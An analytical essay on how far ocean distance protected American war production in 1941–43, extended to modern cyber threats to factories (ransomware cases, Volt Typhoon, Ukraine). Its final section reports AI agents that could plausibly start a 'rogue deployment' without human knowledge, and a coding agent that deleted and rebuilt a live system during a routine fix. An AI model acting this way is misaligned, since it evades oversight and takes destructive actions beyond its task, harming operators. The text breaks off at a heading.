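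September 1942 is the best date for when shipbuilding in the United States overtook sinkings. American yards alone built almost 700,000 tons that month, while the Allies and neutrals lost 567,000 tons to enemy action. *The Month the Tonnage War was Lost*, a private compilation on the website ww2sunkenships.ca that also counts Canadian building, gives the same month. It shows losses ahead again in one later month, presumably November, when losses from all causes reached 862,000 tons, the highest monthly total of the war. American building must have overtaken the loss of American ships earlier, because 44 per cent of the tonnage lost in 1942 was British, according to the official figures in *Allied Merchant Ship Losses 1939 to 1943* (1944).

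Miller and colleagues put American production at 170 per cent more than German sinkings by July 1942. That cannot be right, because submarines sank 472,000 tons that month, so American yards would have had to build nearly 1.3 million, almost twice what they built two months later.

For the Allies as a whole, a British history reproduced by ibiblio finds that new dry-cargo ships outpaced losses from about the end of July 1942, and new tankers some time before the end of the year. *Losses in Shipping*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past, records that the U.S. Navy Department in April 1943 still announced a net loss of rather more than 1 million gross tons for 1942. This fits the Navy's later figures, which show a deficit of about 1.7 million tons by September and a recovery after that. The fleet did not exceed its September 1939 size until October 1943.

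Cargo ships and the escorts that protected them competed for the same steel. At a White House conference on 23 June 1942, King argued for a large programme of escort vessels. Admiral Emory Land, who headed the Maritime Commission, replied that it would mean building 100 to 150 fewer cargo ships. Those present also agreed that the shortage of shipping would be worst over the next six to eight months, and that none of the new escorts would arrive before early 1943, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *War Shipping Administration Files*.

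Merchant ship construction exceeded losses before the Allies had beaten the U-boats. After leaving the American coast, the U-boats concentrated on convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the range of most aircraft. In March 1943 submarines sank 107 ships worldwide. Long-range bombers and small escort carriers then closed the gap in air cover. The Allies sank 44 submarines in May, and the U-boats withdrew from the main convoy routes. In December 1943 Allied and neutral yards built 1.5 million gross tons of merchant shipping, the most in any month of the war, and submarines sank 87,000 tons.

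## How much of the growth was owed to the oceans?

Enemy attacks did almost no damage to American factories, and by late 1943 Allied shipyards were building far more tonnage than the U-boats sank. But this does not prove that safety caused the growth in production. The United States was also putting millions of unemployed people to work, filling orders placed before Pearl Harbor, and fighting beside allies who faced most of the German army. Two comparisons suggest that safety was neither necessary for growth nor enough to produce it. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union raised their output while under attack, and the United States was just as safe in the First World War but made few weapons for its own army.

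### Idle workers and the case against a miracle

Gropman argues that there was no production miracle because industrial output grew by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944, little faster than the 38 per cent growth in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1924. Extending each period by a year gives 25 per cent for wartime and 53 per cent for peacetime, but that comparison understates wartime growth because factories were already cutting back war work in 1945.

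Both periods began with a lot of slack. There was a sharp recession in 1921, and the United States still had 8.1 million unemployed in 1940. About 5 million people were out of work at the end of 1941, but only 670,000 in 1944. Manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944.

The comparison with the 1920s is a good argument against calling the wartime growth a "miracle". It shows how fast a safe American economy could grow when it had spare workers and plant. It cannot show how much the oceans contributed, because nobody was bombing American factories in either period.

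Much of that slack was gone before Pearl Harbor. Moore (1944), in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials*, tracked 47 commodities, including steel, petroleum and cotton. Their combined output rose 35 per cent between 1939 and 1941 but did not rise in 1942, when munitions output nearly quadrupled. Moore warns that an index with a fixed list of commodities tends to miss the growth of new ones. Even so, most of the increase in munitions in 1942 must have come from diverting materials from civilian goods to weapons.

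Moore also made a rough estimate of unused capacity. Materials output was 3 per cent higher in 1937 than in 1939, so producers had at least that much unused capacity when war began in Europe. They raised output by far more than that in two years, so the 1937 peak understated what they could produce with more workers and new plant.

The First World War suggests that safety from attack was not enough by itself. Between 1914 and 1917 American output of materials rose by 32 per cent, almost as much as in the first three years of the Second World War, and the factories were just as far from the enemy. Yet the American forces that fought in France used mostly French and British munitions. Gropman blames an inept mobilization. The United States was also at war for only nineteen months, and the government did not organise the factories in time to equip its own army.

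The size of the American economy mattered as well. Harrison (1998) estimates in *The economics of World War II* that in 1938, with millions of Americans unemployed, the United States had a gross domestic product (GDP) of $800 billion at 1990 prices. Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan together had a GDP of $686 billion.

### Output under attack

An earlier article, *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988), reproduces estimates of combat munitions by Raymond Goldsmith, a former War Production Board economist. His American figures are lower than the Board's totals because they cover a narrower range of goods. The table gives the estimates in billions of dollars at 1944 American prices.

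| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1943 as a multiple of 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 8.4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

British output nearly doubled between 1940 and 1941, although German aircraft bombed British cities from September 1940 to May 1941. Soviet output rose by about a third in 1942, when German armies held territory where 37 per cent of the Soviet population had lived before the war. That year Soviet factories built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns and 21,700 combat aircraft, not far behind the American totals of 27,000 and 24,900. German output rose by more than half in 1943 while the bombing of Germany grew heavier.

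A country could therefore raise its war output without being safe from attack. American war output grew by such a large multiple partly because it started so low. The United States had hardly rearmed before 1940, and the oceans were one reason it had seen no need to.

War output can grow because the whole economy grows or because a larger share of it goes to war. The next table uses Harrison's figures to separate the two. The British and Japanese shares are calculated at each year's prices, and the others at constant prices.

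| | Change in GDP, 1941 to 1943 | Share of national income going to war, 1941 | Share in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +28 per cent | 11 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Britain | +5 per cent | 53 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Germany | +3 per cent | 52 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Japan | −1 per cent | 27 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Soviet Union | −15 per cent | 28 per cent | 61 per cent |

The Soviet Union made more weapons even as its economy shrank, and its civilians bore the hardship. By the end of 1941, Harrison writes, the government had saved its arms plants, but almost everything else was in chaos. Shortages of steel, coal, electricity, food and housing soon threatened the arms plants too. In the United States, by contrast, household consumption kept rising.

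The American economy was the only one of the five to grow much in these two years. If it had not grown, but the share going to war had still reached 43 per cent, war spending would have been about four times as high in 1943 as in 1941. It was actually about five times as high. An attack would probably have reduced this extra growth first, though a good deal of it came from putting unemployed people to work, and Britain had few of them left by 1941.

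Comparing only these countries introduces a bias, because all of them kept most of their factories out of enemy hands. France mobilized about 5 million soldiers in 1939 but lost most of its factories to Germany when it was defeated in June 1940. By 1943 the French economy was 45 per cent smaller than in 1939, and Germany took between 30 and 40 per cent of French output during the occupation.

Britain and the Soviet Union also had some protection from distance or water. The Channel stopped the German army, and the Soviet government moved many of its arms plants east, beyond the army's reach. Harrison credits that move with saving the specialised arms industry. Without the oceans, the United States might have suffered as Britain or France did, and the value of the oceans depends heavily on which of the two it would have resembled.

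Harrison rejects the general rule, once accepted by some historians, that distance from the fighting made a country try less hard, because Italy and Japan still mobilized relatively little in 1943 although the war had turned against them. Among the Allies, the Soviet Union was nearest the fighting and mobilized most, followed by Britain and then the United States. But the American ranking depends on how one counts the weapons the United States gave away. If they count as the giver's effort, the United States put 53 per cent of its national income into the war in 1943 and Britain 47 per cent.

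### If American factories had suffered Germany's losses

The Allied bombing of Germany offers a rough measure of what a sustained attack can do to an industrial country. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose investigators followed close behind the armies advancing into Germany, concluded that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production. In the ten cities it studied most closely, output fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within weeks. Most factories stood on the edge of town, where few bombs fell. The American bombers in Britain achieved nothing significant before the middle of 1943.

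If bombing of that kind had hit American factories in 1943, output would have been only a little lower. But German aircraft plants, which became a priority target that June, lost much more of their output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimates that bombing denied Germany about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. German factories built about 53,000 in that time, so they lost about a quarter of the 71,000 they would otherwise have built.

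A quarter is certainly too high for 1943 alone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe*, 85.9 per cent of the bombs that the American Army Air Forces dropped on Germany fell after D-Day, in June 1944. The table applies the one-quarter figure to American output as a severe case.

| | Actual, 1942 | Actual, 1943 | 1943 with a quarter lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 47,836 | 85,898 | about 64,100 |
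| Munitions, billion dollars | 31.6 | 56.4 | about 42.1 |

Output would still have been a third higher than in 1942. The United States would have built about 40,000 combat aircraft in 1943, while Germany, Italy and Japan together built just under 35,000.

Annual munitions output rose by $47.9 billion between 1941 and 1943. If a quarter of the 1943 total had been lost, the rise would have been $33.6 billion. By this estimate, about 30 per cent of the growth depended on safety from the kind of bombing that hit German aircraft plants. The estimate is on the high side because it applies the aircraft losses to munitions of every kind.

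Bombing also affects what factories make. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces answers that Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, gave to Allied interrogators. He said that about 30 per cent of the guns Germany made in 1944 were anti-aircraft guns, and that more than half of the arms capacity of its electrical industry went into radar and signals equipment for use against bombers. Speer was a prisoner and his captors were proud of the bombing campaign, so he may have exaggerated its effects, but he was in a position to know them. American factories also made many anti-aircraft guns, including 59,000 at Chrysler, but the forces could send most of these overseas.

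### Why an earlier attack would have been worse

An attack on the United States in 1941 or 1942 might have done more damage to production than the German percentage suggests. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, much of German industry worked only one shift, so managers could replace damaged machines with idle ones. The Survey thought this was because Germany had not fully mobilized. Harrison disputes that, and finds that any slack was in wasteful arms plants, not in civilian living standards. In either case, Germany had some spare capacity. American plants in 1942 were still waiting for machine tools and could not easily have replaced any that an enemy destroyed. Aircraft production was also concentrated in a few places, above all Los Angeles.

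Delay would probably have done the most harm. A bomb on a finished factory stops production until workers repair the damage, but a bomb on a building site in 1942 would have postponed output due in 1943. As a rough illustration, if the whole American programme had run six months late, output in 1943 would have been about halfway between the actual totals for 1942 and 1943.

| Delay to the whole programme | Munitions output in 1943, billion dollars | Loss |
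|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | – |
| Three months | 50.2 | 11 per cent |
| Six months | 44.0 | 22 per cent |
| Twelve months | 31.6 | 44 per cent |

Even if no bombs had fallen in 1943, a six-month delay would have reduced the year's output by almost as much as bombing that destroyed a quarter of it.

One carrier raid could not have delayed the whole programme by nearly as much as six months. Even closing all eight Los Angeles plants for three months would have reduced 1942 aircraft production by less than a tenth. The United States also had millions of unemployed people who could have cleared rubble and rebuilt walls, as foreign workers did in Germany.

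An enemy would have needed an enormous force to do lasting damage. The Allies had as many as 28,000 combat aircraft in use against Germany and dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. In 1941 British bombers, flying from bases a few hundred miles away, dropped 46,000 tons, but German output did not suffer much.

The sums above suggest that the oceans account for between an eighth and a half of the growth in munitions output from 1941 to 1943. The lower figure is for a three-month delay and the higher for a year's delay. About 30 per cent seems a fair middle estimate if the alternative was heavy bombing. If it was invasion, the French case suggests that nearly all of the growth would have been lost.

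Growth on the American scale needed safe factories, idle workers and early orders together, and losing any one of them would have removed a large part of it. The causes' shares therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, so subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the share owed to the other causes.

### The Royal Navy and free security

American planners knew that the Atlantic was a barrier only while a friendly navy controlled it. Kirkpatrick recounts that the outbreak of war in Europe made the Americas safer, because it kept German forces busy and set the British and French fleets against them. As a result, the United States could keep most of its fleet in the Pacific.

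In October 1940 General Marshall told the Paraguayan chief of staff, Nicolas Delgado, that while the British fleet was undefeated "the Western Hemisphere is in little danger of direct attack", but that the situation would be "radically changed" if the fleet surrendered or lost. Marshall had a diplomatic reason to make both points, since he wanted Latin American governments to be calm but willing to cooperate. But American war plans suggest that he believed both. In mid-1940, when a British defeat looked possible, planners concentrated on Rainbow 4, a plan to defend the hemisphere without European allies. After Britain survived that summer's air battles, they turned to Rainbow 5, which would send American forces to fight in Europe and Africa.

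The timing of naval construction also supports Marshall. Most of the carriers from the naval expansion of 1940 were not ready until 1943, and the British fleet made up for their absence for nearly three years.

In a 1960 essay the American historian C. Vann Woodward argued that Americans had been safe behind the oceans for most of their history at very little cost to themselves, partly because Britain paid for the navy that policed the Atlantic. He called this "free security". The phrase describes 1940 well, when Britain spent 44 per cent of its national income on war and the United States spent 2 per cent.

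By 1943 the security was no longer free. The United States was spending as large a share of its income on war as Japan was, and Lend-Lease eventually cost it more than $48 billion, about two thirds of which went to the British Empire. Americans were by then paying for part of the fleet that protected them. The country had also kept only a small army because it had felt safe for so long, so it needed several years to arm.

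The Red Army helped give American industry time to grow. In comparing the two sides, Harrison assumes that about nine tenths of German forces were on the eastern front from 1941 to 1943. The Soviet Union had 11.3 million people under arms in 1942, when the United States had 4 million. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, Germany could have switched its factories to ships and long-range aircraft, but it would still have needed years to build them and bases from which to use them.

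Enemy choices mattered for the same reason. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany had built its air force mainly to support quick victories on land, with little emphasis on bombers that could destroy an enemy's economy. In September 1941 Hitler was so sure of beating the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production. The Atlantic did not cause these mistakes, or at least gambles, but geography made them more likely. Germany's nearest enemies were on land, and a bomber fleet able to reach Detroit would have taken resources from the armies fighting them.

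### What the oceans provided

Protection from damage is the most obvious benefit and the only one the bombing comparison measures. It was also the most complete, although it did not cover ships.

Time was probably worth more, because American leaders could spend almost four years setting up one weak production agency after another and still see output peak well over a year before Japan surrendered. Harrison observes that a single mistake by Hitler could be disastrous for Germany, while Roosevelt's mistakes after Pearl Harbor carried much smaller risks. Roosevelt's margin for error came partly from distance and partly from British and Soviet resistance, which kept Germany from winning quickly.

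Warning of an attack was the least reliable of the benefits. Kirkpatrick thinks that thousands of miles of water would have given the United States ample notice. That is true of an invasion, since an enemy could hardly gather troopships and seize bases on the way unseen, but the attack on Pearl Harbor showed that a carrier raid could arrive without such notice.

Safety at home also freed the United States to send its forces abroad. On 11 December 1941 Congress allowed the Army to use its troops anywhere in the world and extended draftees' service until six months after the war. By March 1942 the Army had abolished its new Eastern Theater of Operations, and it abolished the Western one later that year, because it could not both garrison the long frontiers and train a mass army. If the Army had kept large forces at home, the factories would have been just as safe, but much of their output could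 not have been used against Germany and Japan.

Finally, the country was a base for striking back, where the Army could train its new divisions and air force without interruption. But it was so far from Europe that every tank sent there had to cross the Atlantic, and a B-24 bomber, with a range of about 3,500 miles, could not fly from Maine to Germany and back. The United States therefore needed Britain as a forward base, just as Germany would have needed one in Canada or Brazil to attack the United States.

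## Can a hostile state stop distant factories today?

To bomb American factories regularly in 1942, Germany would have needed an airfield in Nova Scotia or somewhere as close. An attacker using computer networks needs no nearby base, and missiles have been able to cross the oceans for decades. American defence officials have concluded that the country is no longer a sanctuary. Whether that is true for its factories depends on how long an attacker could keep them shut.

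### "No longer a sanctuary"

In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference in Virginia that the homeland would not be the sanctuary it had been, according to AFCEA's *Security Threats to United States Broaden, Deepen*. The armed forces run many of their worldwide operations from the United States, so an attack on the country's computers or power grid could disrupt those operations anywhere. Dempsey repeated the warning in 2013, adding that even middling military powers now had intercontinental missiles.

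In *Defending the Nation at Network Speed*, a speech at the Brookings Institution, Dempsey (2013) reported that intrusions into critical infrastructure had increased 17-fold since he became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2011. He did not explain how the intrusions were counted. His main example of a destructive attack was a virus that wiped 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco's office network was down for more than a week, but the company kept pumping oil.

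In its 2018 *National Defense Strategy*, the Defense Department adopted Dempsey's claim as policy. "It is now undeniable that the homeland is no longer a sanctuary," the department wrote, citing terrorism, attacks on computers and political subversion. In *The border and beyond*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, Starling-Daniels and Cowley (2025) repeat the claim and include arms plants, chip factories, ports and the power grid among the likely targets. They think an enemy might attack these to keep the United States out of a war elsewhere.

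The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), issued in January, puts defence of the homeland first and warns of growing nuclear, conventional, space and cyber threats to it. Its two-sentence plan for dealing with cyber threats promises better defences for military and "certain civilian targets" and further options for deterring attackers. Border control, drug traffickers and access to Greenland and the Panama Canal all come earlier in the document. Fox News summed up the strategy as arguing that distance was no longer a shield. Yet in March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told senators that the country enjoyed an "enviable geostrategic position" (ODNI, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the oceans still make an invasion extremely difficult but do nothing to stop a network attack.

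### Safe because the enemy holds back

Deveraux (2023), an Army strategist, objects in *A Sanctuary No Longer* that the slogan treats very different dangers as one. Deveraux sees little new in the missile threat. Russia and China have been able to hit the United States from their own territory for decades, but have not done so because the United States would strike back. North Korea has probably gained the same ability recently. The real change, for Deveraux, is attacks through networks, which a government can deny having made.

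He uses "sanctuary" in a political sense, to mean a place that an enemy leaves alone for fear of escalation. American forces avoided bombing mainland China during the Korean War because they feared a wider war. North Vietnamese troops retreated into Laos and Cambodia believing that American forces could not follow, although some eventually did. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union armed each other's enemies but did not attack each other's territory.

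An enemy can attack a political sanctuary, which stays safe only while the enemy fears the response. The oceans gave American factories a different kind of safety in 1942, when Germany would have bombed Detroit if it could.

Deniability weakens that fear. Investigators may need months to trace a network attack, and proving who was behind it may mean revealing secret sources. The attacking government can blame criminals and even arrest a few. If nobody has died, the public may not be angry enough to support retaliation. Deveraux's example is a war with China in which a network attack slows American troops moving from their forts to the ports.

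His argument is convincing for small attacks, but less so for an attack large enough to affect war production. China could plausibly blame criminals if a single port lost its computers for two days, but no president would wait for technical proof if several hundred arms plants stopped in the week that China attacked Taiwan. Deterrence might therefore still prevent the most damaging attack, though it would be weaker if American forces were already bombing targets in China. Deveraux similarly thinks an enemy is unlikely to fire missiles at the United States unless someone has already violated the enemy's own sanctuary.

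He also notes that Dempsey spoke during a fight over the defence budget, when a frightening claim was useful. But the Defense Department kept making the claim after its budget grew.

### From a stolen password to a stopped production line

An attacker can stop a factory without touching its machines. Ransomware, which scrambles a company's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them, usually works like this:

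1. The attackers enter the office network with a stolen password, by deceiving an employee, or through a flaw in equipment connected to the internet.
2. They move from computer to computer, looking for accounts with wider access.
3. They scramble the files, and often steal copies as well.
4. The company disconnects its other systems to keep the damage from spreading. Production stops because staff can no longer see orders, parts lists or shipping documents.

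After a network break-in, the company itself often halts operations, as Colonial Pipeline did in May 2021. Its line carries about 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast, about eight times what the Big Inch carried. Criminals got into the office network with one stolen password. As far as anyone has established, they had not reached the equipment that ran the pumps, but the company shut down the whole pipeline because it could not be sure. The shutdown interrupted the East Coast's fuel supply on a scale that had taken a submarine campaign in 1942, and within days thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel.

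An attacker can also stop a factory by attacking one of its suppliers. In March 2022 Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day after a cyberattack on Kojima, which made plastic parts for it. Toyota kept few parts in stock, so it could not build cars without Kojima's deliveries. *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on a Reuters tally of that year's attacks, in which deceived employees and contractors' accounts come up repeatedly.

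Attackers can do physical damage if they reach the industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power stations and production lines. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written. It made uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. Outside experts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. The designers needed detailed knowledge of that one plant, and Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months.

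An attacker can also target a factory indirectly by cutting off its electricity or transport. This could stop many plants at once, but it would affect hospitals and homes too, making retaliation more likely.

### How long production stays down

The cases below are among the best documented, apart from the last, which is very recent.

| Case | Time lost | Cost or lost output |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017, worldwide | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days; some companies took much longer | More than $10 billion, by a White House estimate |
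| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | About five days, then a few more to return to normal | A ransom of $4.4 million, plus fuel shortages |
| Toyota, March 2022 | One day | About 13,000 vehicles |
| Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025 | Just over five weeks before a gradual restart; normal output by mid-November | £1.9 billion to the British economy, by one estimate |
| LG Energy Solution, December 2026 | Seven of 15 plants running again by the next day | Not yet known |

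Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its systems at the start of September 2025 and began to restart production on 8 October. Its British plants normally built almost 5,000 cars a week, so they lost about 25,000. British car output that September was 27 per cent lower than a year earlier. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that measures such events, estimated that the incident cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Many were small suppliers, and the government guaranteed a loan of £1.5 billion to keep money flowing to them.

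More companies stopped production in 2026. Coca-Cola shut down production lines at its Fairlife dairy business after a ransomware attack (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Coca-Cola shuts down Fairlife dairy production lines following ransomware attack*). In August an attack disrupted orders and shipping at Boston Scientific, which makes medical devices. Staff at its Irish plants were sent home or told not to come in, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations*. On 6 December LG Energy Solution, one of the world's largest makers of car batteries, detected an attack and halted production worldwide. The first seven plants to reopen were all in the United States (Antoniuk, 2026, *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*). The company had found no sign that the attackers controlled its factories.

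Small companies can find it harder to recover from an attack. *Шесть недель без работы — и 37 лет истории коту под хвост* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, reports that the German textile company ZEGO went bankrupt after an attack stopped its work for six weeks. If an arms programme depends on one small supplier, such a bankruptcy could delay it longer than the attack itself.

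These figures may understate what a state could do, because criminals who want payment have a reason to let their victims recover. NotPetya is a better guide. Russian military intelligence released it through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It interrupted production at the American drug company Merck, which had to borrow vaccine from a government stockpile. Russia thus stopped distant factories, though apparently without aiming at them, and most of the affected companies were working again within weeks.

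Bombing reduced the output of German aircraft plants by about a quarter between July 1943 and December 1944. An equal loss today would be thirteen weeks of output a year. To cause it, an enemy would have to shut every American arms plant two or three times a year if each stoppage lasted as long as Jaguar Land Rover's, or about 18 times if each lasted as long as Colonial's. It would probably need even more attacks, because factories can make up some lost output with overtime and will repair the weakness that let the attacker in. An enemy could save effort by attacking something that many plants share, such as a power grid or a common piece of software.

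### Volt Typhoon

Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. American officials accuse a Chinese state group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, of doing this on a large scale. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group has been getting into infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland since mid-2021. Manufacturing was among the sectors affected, along with communications, utilities and transport. The intruders mostly use stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on a computer, so defenders have little unfamiliar software to find.

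Assessments of the group's purpose have become more confident. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the American cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI had high confidence that it was preparing to move from office networks to control systems and disrupt them. They found that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. The 2025 intelligence assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, referred to access "for attacks during crisis or conflict". According to WaterISAC, the 2026 assessment still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure. Such operations can last for years. Lawfare reports that a network of hijacked devices, which the Justice Department linked to another Chinese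 group, ran from May 2020 until September 2024.

The latest findings come from Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the American telecoms company Lumen. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that since late 2023 Volt Typhoon has hidden its traffic by passing it through chains of hijacked office routers and other devices. The group uses each chain for about four hours on average before taking it apart, and can build a new one in under two minutes. The FBI disrupted an earlier relay network in early 2024, but the researchers see no single network to take down this time. They have notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, energy companies and railways. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, adds, citing unnamed sources, that the operation also affected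 Energy Department facilities and utilities.

Being listed as a victim does not mean that an intruder controls a company's machinery, and the published findings on Volt Typhoon describe access, not sabotage. Several other Chinese groups are also active. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, that one of these other groups had used against infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. The group's victims included power companies and defence contractors, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

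The access is well established, but China's intentions for it have to be inferred, mainly from the choice of targets. Intruders spent more than 300 days in the network of a local electricity and water company in Littleton, Massachusetts, and collected information about how its control systems worked. A small water utility has few secrets worth stealing, so this looks much more like preparation for sabotage than ordinary espionage. China denies any involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva that the American side took as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan. Even if the American interpretation is right, nobody outside the Chinese government knows under what conditions it would use the access, and Chinese leaders might find it most useful as an unspoken threat.

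Removing the intruders is difficult. A researcher quoted by The Record thinks that some of the largest electricity companies can find and remove them, but that many water utilities never will. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the latest official assessment still understates the cyber danger.

### The sceptics and the war in Ukraine

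Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, argued that people who warned of cyber war confused what an attacker could do with what it would gain. A blackout helps the attacker little unless it changes what the enemy does, and power usually comes back on. Gartzke therefore expected network attacks to accompany armed force and rarely to replace it.

Sceptics also point to practical difficulties. Hidden access may vanish when a company updates its software, so an attacker can't be sure of having it on the day a war begins. Using it shows the defender what to fix, which makes the same attack hard to repeat. And when only data is lost, a company with good backups can restore it. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied Russian operations in Ukraine, found that attackers had to trade off speed, strength of effect and control. Attackers who hurried achieved little, and aiming for a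 large effect risked discovery or, as with NotPetya, unintended damage.

Ukraine is the best test, since a capable state has attacked its networks for more than a decade, including during a full-scale war.

| Date | Russian network attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Attackers open circuit breakers at three electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lose power for up to six hours |
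| December 2016 | Malicious software shuts down a substation near Kyiv | Part of the city loses power for about an hour |
| February 2022 | Attackers disable modems of the Viasat satellite network as the invasion begins | Tens of thousands of users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lose their connection |
| April 2022 | Software designed to cut off power in one region | Defenders stop it in time |
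| October 2022 | Attackers open breakers at a substation during a missile bombardment | A local power cut |
| December 2023 | Attackers wipe servers at Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator | About 24 million customers lose service, many for days |

Missiles and drones did far more lasting damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than the 2015 cyberattack. In the spring of 2024 they put about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity out of action, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Workers ended the 2015 blackout by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but they can't restore a destroyed turbine hall that way.

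This evidence supports the sceptics on repair and repetition, since no network attack kept Ukrainian power off for as long as a day. It supports them less on timing, because Russia hit Viasat within about an hour of the invasion and caused the October 2022 power cut during a missile attack. Preparation was slow, however. The intruders had been inside Kyivstar for at least seven months before they struck.

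Ukraine is still an imperfect guide to what China could do to the United States. The Ukrainians had eight years of practice before the invasion, extensive help from Western companies, and an old grid that staff could run by hand. Russia also had missiles within range, so it needed network attacks less. China would have fewer ways to hit American factories without risking nuclear war, and it may have been preparing its access to networks for longer and in more places. An attack on many American companies at once could also leave too few specialists to repair all their systems quickly. Ukraine's experience suggests that a stoppage of months is unlikely, but does not rule one out.

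### What happens to the gradient

In the earlier illustration of Boulding's gradient, country B had 70 units of strength at home but only 10 on country A's coast. Over a network, B would still have nearly all 70 on A's coast, because a command from Beijing reaches Detroit in a fraction of a second and costs no more to send than one going across the street.

But those units can do less once they reach a factory. An attacker can steal data or shut down an office network from anywhere, and can sometimes wreck a machine if it has learned enough about that particular plant. It cannot capture the site or keep repair crews out, and it would still need a missile, an aircraft or a saboteur to destroy the building. Distance makes most of those as difficult to use as Boulding thought. His gradient therefore no longer applies to breaking into a factory's computers, but it still applies to most ways of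 putting the factory out of action for good.

However far away a factory is, attackers need time to get through each network between the internet and its machinery, and every plant is somewhat different. A network attack also tends to make the next one harder, at least against the same target, because the defenders remove the intruders and change their systems. A German air base in Nova Scotia in 1942, by contrast, would have made each later raid easier.

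On the evidence so far, a hostile state could probably stop many American factories for days and some for weeks. No state has yet shown that it can keep a country's industry shut for months. Only a sustained attack ends a sanctuary, so American factories may still have one. It is much less secure than the one they had from 1941 to 1943, because it depends on quick repair and the enemy's restraint.

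The length of the war would matter as well. A country could make up for five weeks' lost production in a war of several years. If the war lasted only several weeks, weapons not yet built would arrive too late to be used, and an enemy would gain more by stopping the ports and railways that carry existing ones. Deveraux emphasises this danger, and the presence of transport companies among Volt Typhoon's victims is consistent with it. A long campaign against the factories themselves would take many skilled people to study each plant and find new ways in after every repair. The shortage of such people protects industry at present, but AI agents may be able to do much of their work.

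## Would anything shield industry from an AI adversary on global networks?

A hostile state can attack only as many factories at once as its trained people can study. That limit might not apply to an AI system outside human control, meaning one that pursues its own course and that its developers or operators can no longer stop or correct. Such a system could run many copies of itself. The Atlantic separated German factories from American ones, but the AI system would have no territory of its own. It would run on computers inside the countries it opposed, perhaps a few miles from the plants it attacked.

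### How an AI system could get out of control

Nobody had confirmed such a case by June 2026, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which looks for ways to detect one. Current systems may have some of the necessary abilities. In February and March 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the companies' AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. This was not a full audit, because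 the four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn silently.

Bollinger and colleagues think the nearer danger is an AI system that an organisation has installed itself. In December 2025 a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was assigned a routine bug fix and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A factory's outer defences would not stop such an agent, because the company has already let it in. People also tend to check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful. But a 13-hour stoppage is short, and the agent caused it by doing its assigned job badly, not by attacking anyone.

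### What it could reach

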